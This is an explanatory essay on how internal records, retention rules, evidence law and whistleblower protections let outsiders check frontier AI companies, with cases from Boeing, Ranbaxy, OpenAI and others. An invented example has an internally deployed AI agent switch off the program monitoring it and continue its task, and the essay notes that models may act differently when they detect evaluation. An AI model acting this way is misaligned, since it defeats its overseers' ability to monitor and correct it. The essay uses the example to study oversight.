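# Internal records and whistleblower channels in the oversight of frontier AI companies

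## Why outside oversight depends on records and insiders

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Several groups outside these companies try to judge how safely they work. Regulators enforce statutes, courts hear claims after someone has come to harm, and independent evaluators such as METR test a company's models or examine its incidents. These outsiders are not present when the company runs a test, reads the result and decides what to do about it, so they find out later from documents the company kept or from someone who worked there. Insiders who report misconduct or danger at the company are called whistleblowers.

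A company that makes a risky product usually studies it first and most closely, and has commercial reasons to be selective about what it shares. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces this information gap, which long predates AI, through the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Litigation eventually exposed the evidence, and in 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years. In the energy industry, a Stanford engineer told a task force of the American Petroleum Institute that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet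 that played down the risk. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The cases are relevant here because the documents existed and survived, yet the public still learned of them far too late.

Outsiders had a partial remedy in both cases because they could do their own research. Epidemiologists could study smokers and academic climate scientists could model the atmosphere without any company's permission, and they reached much the same conclusions as the companies' own researchers. But outsiders can experiment on an unreleased AI model only if the developer grants them access.

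Companies also use these models internally before releasing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released, because a company gains a great deal by applying its best model to AI research and gives less away to competitors by not selling it. An internal version may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public product. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies run such systems with little scrutiny. They concede that no public evidence points either way, though people inside the companies know whether it is true.

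Developers are not especially transparent about their released products either. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. The developers averaged 31 percent for disclosing measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of models in use. Those scores predate the laws that now require some disclosure.

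### Trust but verify

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The report's central idea is "trust but verify". Developers understand their technology better than any agency does, so policy should draw on their expertise and have them disclose what they find. Other people must then be able to check the claims. Bommasani and colleagues rely on protections for whistleblowers and independent researchers to make this checking possible, since disclosure alone lets a company present its evidence as it likes.

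Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, connect the approach to what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to produce evidence now is meant to make later rules better informed. (Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to the California agency that receives companies' incident reports, which is worth knowing when weighing their view of the approach.)

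Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims by testing its model. For example, an evaluator with access can test the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. But many of the claims that matter are about the company's conduct: that it assessed a model before staff began using it, that it followed its own safety policy, or that no one had warned of the fault that later caused harm. No test of the model can settle these. Tests can also give misleading results about the model itself, because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, models can often detect that someone is evaluating them and may behave differently in real use.

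There are serious objections to opening companies up. Disclosure can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, and reporting takes time. Bommasani and colleagues answer that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own purposes, so sharing it takes little extra work, and that sensitive material can go to a government body or an auditor instead of the public. This answer is persuasive for information that somebody has written down, but it does not help with a decision that left no record.

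### Whom the main laws cover

California put the idea into law in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law is meant to give the state and the public timely information about the most serious risks from the most advanced models. It covers frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, count as "large" frontier developers and have additional duties.

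The Act is mostly concerned with catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines narrowly. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in one incident, contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
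- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish its report on a new model until release. While only the company's staff use the model, a large developer must still send the state periodic summaries of any risk assessments.

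The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same purpose. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Its computing and revenue thresholds match California's because of amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

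The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly, covering all providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market and adding duties for the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk". These added duties concern large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR's July 2026 comparison of the laws gives the usual threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The EU's AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. The Safety and Security chapter of the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta declined and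 must show compliance by other means. The AI Office has had power to enforce the Act against model providers since 2 August 2026.

### From event to consequence

Each of these laws can affect what a company does only if someone records an event, the record survives, a person who knows of it can report it, the recipient can act, and consequences follow, in that order.

An invented example shows how easily outside oversight fails. Ines is an engineer at a large frontier developer, where colleagues already use an unreleased model for programming. One night the model, working autonomously as an agent, switches off the program that monitors it and continues its task. Ines posts the evidence in her team's chat and writes that internal use should stop until someone fixes the fault. Her manager replies that the release is two weeks away and that work will continue. Four months later, a state agency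 asks whether the model has ever interfered with its monitoring, and the company says no. If oversight works, Ines tells the agency about the exchange, the agency obtains it, and the company pays a penalty and repairs its monitoring.

Suppose first that Ines had raised the matter only in conversation. There would be no contemporaneous record, which is a note, message, minute or log made at the time of the event it describes, or very soon after. The agency would have to weigh her memory against her manager's. It might still find the agent transcript, the stored sequence of the AI agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results. Establishing what an AI system did, for instance in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, requires records of this kind. But the transcript would show only what the model did, not that the manager knew.

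Or suppose Ines did write her warning down, but the chat system deleted it after 90 days under an ordinary retention schedule, the company's standing rule on how long it keeps each kind of record. A legal hold, an internal order to stop deleting records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation, would have saved the messages, but nobody had yet seen a reason to issue one. If the company already had a duty to preserve them, their loss is spoliation, which a court may take seriously. Even if the warning survived, outsiders might not see it. If Ines had sent it to the company's lawyers to get legal advice, the company might withhold it under privilege, the right to keep such communications confidential.

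The third link is Ines. She could use an internal channel, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee, though she may not trust it if her manager will receive the complaint. She could also go to the agency, but she would need to know whether her report would be a protected disclosure, which is a report her employer cannot legally punish her for making. That depends on the law's personal scope (which people it protects) and its material scope (which subjects they may report). SB 53's special protections, for example, apply to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds programming tools may fall outside that group and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If Ines wrongly assumes she is protected, she risks retaliation such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay.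 Staff at other companies have probably drawn conclusions about this risk from OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers in October 2026, the reasons for which are disputed.

Even if an insider reports a problem, the agency may lack the power to demand the relevant transcript or the staff to interpret it. If it does confirm every detail, it may still find that the company broke no rule. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not violate any existing law. SB 53 has since partly closed this gap by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by that requirement and a smaller share for the others.

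If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Making one link perfect would raise that only to 41%. The 80% figure is invented, and real links affect one another. An engineer who knows that the transcript still exists will probably be more willing to report, while a manager who expects investigators to read the team's messages may stop writing things down. Strengthening one link can therefore do more or less good than the arithmetic suggests.

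The first of those effects is the reason to treat records and whistleblowers together. If Ines reports the incident without documents, the company can easily deny it by calling her mistaken or disgruntled, and the agency has little evidence to counter that. But agencies rarely find the right documents without someone to point to them, because a large company generates far more messages and transcripts than any agency could read, and an agency that doesn't know about an incident can't ask for the records of it. Ines can name the channel, the date and the model. She can also explain that when her manager wrote "same as last time", he was referring to an actual earlier incident. The records may also show that she was wrong and that the monitoring program had crashed by itself an hour earlier, which the company would want to be able to prove.

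## Notes and messages written at the time

Ines's chat message would probably be better evidence than anything she could tell the agency four months later. When she posted it, she didn't know how the release would turn out, she had no quarrel with her employer, and no lawyer had advised her. By the time the agency calls, she may resent the company, and her manager has a job to protect.

People also misremember when they aren't trying to mislead anyone. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students before President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow to estimate the chances of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. An engineer who testifies after an accident has the same difficulty recalling how likely she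 thought each problem was, because she now knows which of her worries mattered.

A note written at the time is good evidence of what its author believed on a particular date, and many legal questions depend on that. For example, a company that gives a regulator a false answer faces much more serious consequences if its staff knew the answer was false. Such a note can still be wrong, because its author may have been misinformed, joking or angry.

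### How such writing gets into a US court

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove the truth of what it asserts. One reason is that the other side cannot cross-examine a document. Three exceptions in the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most for notes and messages.

The broadest of these rules covers an opposing party's own statements (Rule 801(d)(2)). If an agency sues a company, it can use what the company's employees wrote about matters within the scope of their jobs while they worked there. The statements need not be shown to be reliable, on the theory that a party cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. Ines's warning and her manager's reply would both be admitted this way. The company could not use the same rule to introduce its own messages in its defence.

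Either side can use business records under Rule 803(6), but the conditions are stricter. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a train driver's account of a crash, which he gave to his railroad two days later, because such reports were mainly for use in lawsuits, not in running trains. A log that staff fill in after every model test would probably qualify, while a private diary usually would not.

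The third exception, recorded recollection (Rule 803(5)), applies when a witness once knew something but can no longer recall it well enough to testify fully. If she made or approved a note while the matter was fresh, and the note accurately reflects what she knew, her lawyer may read it to the jury. The note itself can become an exhibit only if the other side offers it.

These rules bind courts. Regulators, legislators and journalists can generally use a message in any form, if they can get hold of it.

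### The Boeing pilots' messages

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, and his team dealt with the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training airline pilots would need. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The FAA group had understood that MCAS would operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. On 15 November 2016 Forkner told a colleague, Patrik Gustavsson, in an instant message that MCAS was now active at low speed and was "running rampant" in the simulator. He added that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Gustavsson replied that it wasn't a lie, since nobody had told the two of them. Two months later Forkner asked the FAA to delete a reference to MCAS from its report on pilot training.

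A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. In February 2019, Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department, which had opened a criminal investigation. In March, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 more, and regulators grounded the fleet. Boeing did not give the FAA the messages until October, after the agency had spent months considering whether the aircraft could fly again. Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, demanded an immediate explanation of the delay. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that he had known of the messages early in the year and had left the matter to the company's lawyers.

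Nobody can say whether the FAA would have acted before the second crash if it had seen the messages in February. The messages concerned training and manuals, and by then everyone knew that MCAS had played a part in the first crash. But the FAA would have learned from them that it had based its training decision on an outdated description of the software. Boeing's lawyers seem to have treated the messages as evidence in a prosecution, and nobody made sure that the FAA also had them.

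The messages had uneven effects in court. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement that deferred its prosecution, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. It agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. Because Boeing settled, no jury considered the messages in its case. Prosecutors then charged Forkner, one of the two pilots. His lawyers argued that engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS, and that his messages described a malfunctioning simulator. The word "unknowingly" in the messages also made it harder for prosecutors to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of all four remaining counts in under two hours.

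### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Unlike Forkner, Carmen Segarra created evidence deliberately. She joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in late 2011 as an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She took notes in meetings, but colleagues disputed her account of what people had said, so she began recording secretly and made about 46 hours of recordings. New York law allows this if one participant consents, and she was a participant.

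Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest of the kind that Federal Reserve guidance called for. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, and she sued in 2013. A judge dismissed the case the following April without deciding whose account was true. The statute she relied on protected only reports about violations of a law or regulation, and the guidance was neither, so her records did not help her case.

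Carmen Segarra's recordings had more effect outside court. ProPublica and *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014, in which a senior Fed official described a Goldman transaction as "legal but shady" and examiners worried about pressing the bank too hard. The day before a Senate subcommittee hearing that November, the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers. The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said that it had dismissed her for her performance. Journalists chose the excerpts, and the recordings can't settle whether her finding about Goldman was right, but they made it very hard to deny that the conversations took place. They were also consistent with a confidential report that the New York Fed had commissioned in 2009 from David Beim, a Columbia professor, who found its staff too deferential to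 banks and afraid to speak up.

### Greg Brockman's journal

The best-known private notes from an AI company come from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, and Musk gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more money than donors would give, and discussed creating a for-profit company. On 20 September that year, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk. In August 2024 Musk sued, claiming Altman and Brockman had deceived him.

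Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's files in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. No outsider had seen them in the nearly seven years before the suit. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after talking to Sutskever, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end".

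On 15 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request to reject Musk's claims without a trial. In her reasons (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), she relied on the journal for one element of the fraud claim, a knowingly false statement. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". A judge ruling on such a motion must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, so she was deciding only that a jury might reasonably read the entries that way. A legal blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), noted that some other possible readings were innocuous.

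The next day, OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In these, the line about not being able to say they were committed is followed by a draft of what they should say instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. According to OpenAI, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on specific terms, and Brockman was explaining to himself why it would be dishonest to accept. That reading is plausible, and the judge's analysis shortened Brockman's sentence, leaving out his condition that the commitment would be a lie *if* they converted soon afterwards. The wider context doesn't clear him, though, because according to the order he assured Musk both before and after that entry that he wanted to continue as a nonprofit.

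OpenAI's post gives a second, stronger example. Musk's lawyers quoted notes of a September 2017 call to show that he insisted on OpenAI remaining an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full sentence, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something" that is philanthropic and also "B-corp or C-corp". The judge's summary of the facts repeats the shortened version. However, OpenAI is a party to the case, and its extracts also have gaps.

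The journal had lost some of its legal importance by the time the trial opened in April. Musk's lawyers had asked to drop the fraud counts to simplify the case for jurors, according to Blockport's *Judge drops fraud claims in Musk’s case against OpenAI*. That left unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, had already doubted that the notes could win the case. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, that it was hard to see a fraud unless the founders had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Guilt recorded in a diary about breaking a promise doesn't establish that the promise was legally enforceable.

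Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, used the journal heavily. Brockman testified on 4 May that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked why he had not given $29 billion of it to the nonprofit (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Local News Matters described this as Molo's strongest moment. Brockman explained that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

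On 18 May, after two hours' deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide what Brockman had intended. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. An appeal may be difficult, because whether he sued too late is a question of fact, and the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, according to Fortune (2026).

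Other writing from the time probably hurt Musk on this point. In her January order, the judge listed the evidence OpenAI relied on to show that he knew of its plans years earlier. Altman emailed him a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. The jury gave no reasons, but these messages were dated and he could not easily explain them away.

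### The memos behind Altman's dismissal

The same lawsuit revealed records of an event more closely related to the oversight of AI, the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

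Sutskever, who had been one of those directors, testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent members. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the supporting material was screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had also written a memo about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but a copy survived and Musk's lawyers questioned him about it. He admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. The memo is therefore good evidence of why the board acted but much weaker evidence of what Altman did. Jurors at the 2026 trial also heard testimony about the decision from two other former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, according to AP.

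OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. According to a summary the company published in March 2024, the firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security. They thought the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm appears to have written no report. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that it had delivered its findings in oral briefings. An agency could still seek the underlying documents and question the witnesses, but it would have no report showing how the lawyers had weighed each allegation.

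### How companies keep things off the record

Like oral findings, discouraging employees from writing things down leaves outsiders with little to read. In 2014, General Motors published an investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas into why it had taken about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. Some employees told him that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Valukas could not find a lawyer who had given that instruction. Without notes, he often couldn't establish who had attended a meeting or what they had decided.

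Staff can also copy a lawyer into what they write, which may let the company withhold it as privileged. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an ordinary business email should not make it privileged. In practice the company first decides what to withhold, and an opponent must challenge that decision after seeing little more than a list of dates, names and subjects. In 2022 the Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to add a lawyer and a request for advice to sensitive emails, and said the lawyers often did not reply. Google denied doing anything improper, and the judge declined to punish it.

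In September 2025, several current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children's use of virtual reality. They said that after Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block sensitive research, and that researchers were advised to run some of these studies under attorney-client privilege. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told a Senate subcommittee about an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn testified that his superiors ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

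Meta replied that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires a company to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. That could justify deleting the recording, but it is a weaker reason for keeping no anonymous record that a researcher had heard such a report, which is the record a regulator would most want. The number of approved studies does not address the complaint, because the employees objected to what lawyers did to particular studies.

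### Does exposure make people less candid?

Companies object that people will stop writing frankly if strangers may one day read their notes. The GM case suggests they are partly right, and a change at the Federal Reserve allows a better test. In 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). But they found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly as well, and judged this effect somewhat larger.

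Those members knew that the public would eventually read every word. An engineer at an AI company faces only a small chance that an investigator will someday read a few of her messages, so she should be less guarded. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), when it doubted that presidential advisers would temper their remarks because of an occasional criminal subpoena. The Court probably underestimated how guarded people become after a colleague's messages have appeared on the front page, and Brockman's experience will have taught many executives not to keep a journal.

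The loss of candour also hampers work inside the company. If an engineer won't write down that a monitor is failing, the next shift will find it harder to repair, so a company that discourages such messages gives up some safety to reduce its legal exposure. Investigators can make candour less risky by keeping material confidential where they can and by requesting messages about a particular incident rather than everything an employee wrote that year.

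Quoting notes fairly also helps. When one side introduces part of a document, Rule 106 lets the other side require any other part that in fairness should be considered with it, and since December 2023 a hearsay objection cannot block it. Newspapers and legislative hearings have no such rule. Ines's manager wrote "same as last time", which looks like indifference on its own. To show the context, the manager would need the whole thread to survive, including the messages about the earlier incident and how the team had fixed it.

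## Records that a rule requires: drug plants and aircraft

No rule required Brockman to keep a journal or the Boeing pilots to write their messages, and if they hadn't, outsiders would have had nothing to read. Drug makers and aviation companies also keep records because a regulation, or a procedure that a regulator has approved, specifies who must write what, when and in what form. A missing entry in these records is itself a violation, so an inspector who finds a gap does not have to prove that anything else went wrong that day.

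American drug law treats such gaps severely. The rules for making medicines, known as current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), include detailed record-keeping requirements. A drug made without following CGMP is legally "adulterated", and the company may not sell it, even if every tablet is sound.

### One laboratory result

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) is not binding, but it ties each of these terms to binding regulations.

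Suppose Priya, a chemist, tests tablets that have spent six months in a storage chamber to see whether they will last until their expiry date. Her chromatograph separates the ingredients of a sample and draws a peak for each. She finds 93% of the labelled dose, below the 95% minimum.

- Attributable: Priya logs in under her own name. If the whole laboratory shared a login, nobody could tell who ran the test, so FDA accepts shared accounts only for viewing data.
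- Legible: Other people must be able to read the result for as long as the company has to keep it. They also need the unit, the batch and the instrument, because "93" means nothing by itself.
- Contemporaneous: She records the result when she gets it. She may not write it on scrap paper and copy it into a notebook later.
- Original: The company keeps the instrument's own file. An analyst can redraw the baseline under a peak to make it look larger or smaller, and a reviewer can't examine that on a printout.
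- Accurate: A second person checks the result. Priya may not go on testing samples until one passes, and if she has a sound scientific reason to reject the 93%, the figure stays in the file beside her explanation.

Most such records are now electronic, and a separate rule, 21 CFR Part 11, covers how companies keep them trustworthy. The software must keep an audit trail, which is a secure, time-stamped log of every entry that someone creates, changes or deletes. A change must not hide the earlier value. If Priya changed 93% to 96% on Thursday, her reviewer would see both numbers, her name and the time. FDA compares reading the trail to looking for crossings-out on paper. It also recommends that the people who can alter files and settings be independent of those responsible for the contents.

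An electronically signed record must also show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The software must tie the signature to that record so that nobody can move it to another. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires companies to have written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures. FDA uses discretion in enforcing parts of the rule, including the audit-trail clause, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), but the underlying manufacturing rules still apply.

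FDA inspectors may read and copy all the records that CGMP requires, including an email that authorises the release of a batch. A company that receives a tip that someone has falsified data must investigate it fully rather than handle it informally, whoever the tip came from.

### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drug maker and sold generic medicines around the world. In August 2004 its new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, learned that World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors had found apparently invented results at a contractor that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. Results from different patients were identical. Kumar told Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed research information, to find out how far the problem went across all of Ranbaxy's products and markets. In *Dirty medicine*, the journalist Eban (2013) used interviews and more than 1,000 confidential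 company documents to reconstruct what followed.

Within ten days Thakur's team had enough for a preliminary report to the chief executive. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. Staff described how officials had forged and backdated a procedure, then left the document in a steam room overnight to make it look old. Thakur says senior managers knew about the practices. In an extract that ThePrint published from Eban's later book, an official warns Thakur that he will be out of the company if he continues. But a former regulatory official told Eban that management ordered the review because it didn't know about the practices.

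On 14 October 2004 Kumar showed 24 slides to a board committee. The company secretary, who normally took the minutes, had to leave the room first, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), another extract from the book. The slides described fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. Kumar proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators everything. Only one director seemed surprised, and nobody offered support. Kumar resigned within two days.

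Ranbaxy withdrew seven AIDS drugs from WHO's approved list that November but kept quiet about the rest. To outsiders, the withdrawal looked like a firm response to a bad contractor. Internal auditors then spent ten weeks in Thakur's department. In April 2005 the company accused him of viewing pornography at work, and he resigned. He says the company's IT staff planted the evidence.

That August he wrote to several regulators under a false name and got no reply. A more direct appeal to the head of the FDA led to a conference call, but ten days later the agency approved another Ranbaxy AIDS drug, this one for children. Thakur later said the company's failure to correct the problems "left me with no choice but to alert healthcare authorities" (Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013)).

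Inspectors had given Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib a clean result in December 2004. In February 2006 they knew where to look because of his information, and they found that staff routinely threw away raw data, that a written procedure allowed this, and that storage chambers were full of samples with no logbooks.

Even so, the consequences took years. The FDA sent a warning letter in June 2006, and federal agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters in February 2007. The agency did not block imports of 30 products until September 2008, and it had approved 11 of them after Thakur first made contact. A 2012 court order required outside audits and a new office of data reliability inside the company, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

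On 13 May 2013, seven years and nine months after Thakur's first emails, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for knowingly making false statements to the FDA. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* lists a $130 million fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. The subsidiary also acknowledged that consultants had warned of violations in 2003 and 2005.

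Prosecutors charged no executives. In late 2011, before the case ended, the FDA let Ranbaxy launch a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which brought in $600 million in revenue in six months, more than the whole penalty. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists bans on drugs from two more Ranbaxy plants in the nine months after the plea.

### A complete file can be false

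Some of Ranbaxy's records were missing, but many of the false ones looked in order. In a letter to the company, FDA (2009) described stability tests that Ranbaxy had reported as done after three, six and nine months, when staff had done them on the same day or within a few days of each other. Samples that should have been kept at room temperature had been in refrigerators, some for as long as 201 days by the company's estimate. Batch records carried the signatures or initials of employees who were not in the plant on the dates shown.

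Even Ranbaxy's corrections were unreliable. The company sent the FDA two sets of corrected reports on the same batches of another cholesterol drug, with different test dates and results. Three people had prepared, checked and approved each set. Some of the thousands of errors that the company's audits found may have been careless, but in 2013 the subsidiary admitted making fraudulent statements about test dates at another plant.

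The batch records showed an author, a date and a second signature for each step. To discover that the signatures were false, an inspector needed evidence of who had been at work. Inspectors need to check records made for a regulator against evidence that the company did not prepare for the regulator, such as attendance logs, samples, raw instrument files, or accounts from employees like Thakur.

### Flight recorders and maintenance records

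Aviation relies partly on records that are made automatically. An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder, which captures the pilots' speech, their radio calls and sounds such as alarms. Both record over their oldest material. American rules have long required 25 hours of flight data but only two hours of audio, so if an aircraft stays powered up after an incident, the voice recorder can soon erase the conversation investigators need.

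Since 2018, overwritten cockpit audio has hampered more than 20 investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents. In May 2024 Congress required voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio on new airliners from 2025 and on existing ones by 2030. In June 2025 the NTSB was still pressing the FAA to write the requirement into its regulations.

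Few people may hear cockpit audio. Federal law bars the NTSB from publishing it, though it releases relevant parts of a written transcript. In a lawsuit, a judge can give the parties access to the recording if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, but must order them to keep it confidential. The FAA does not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. These limits make it easier to ask pilots to accept being recorded. They matter more as recordings get longer, because pilots worry that employers could use the recordings to discipline them.

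Mechanics still have to write maintenance records themselves. An entry generally needs a description of the work, the date, and the name of the person who did it. A qualified person signs to approve the aircraft for flight. Factories keep similar records while they build an aircraft. Boeing's procedures require a removal record whenever someone disturbs a part that has passed inspection. Because the FAA approves the company's quality system, skipping the record can break federal rules as well as company policy.

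### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel roughly the size of a door blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after the plane took off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries, and the two seats nearest the hole were empty. The four bolts that should have held the plug had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

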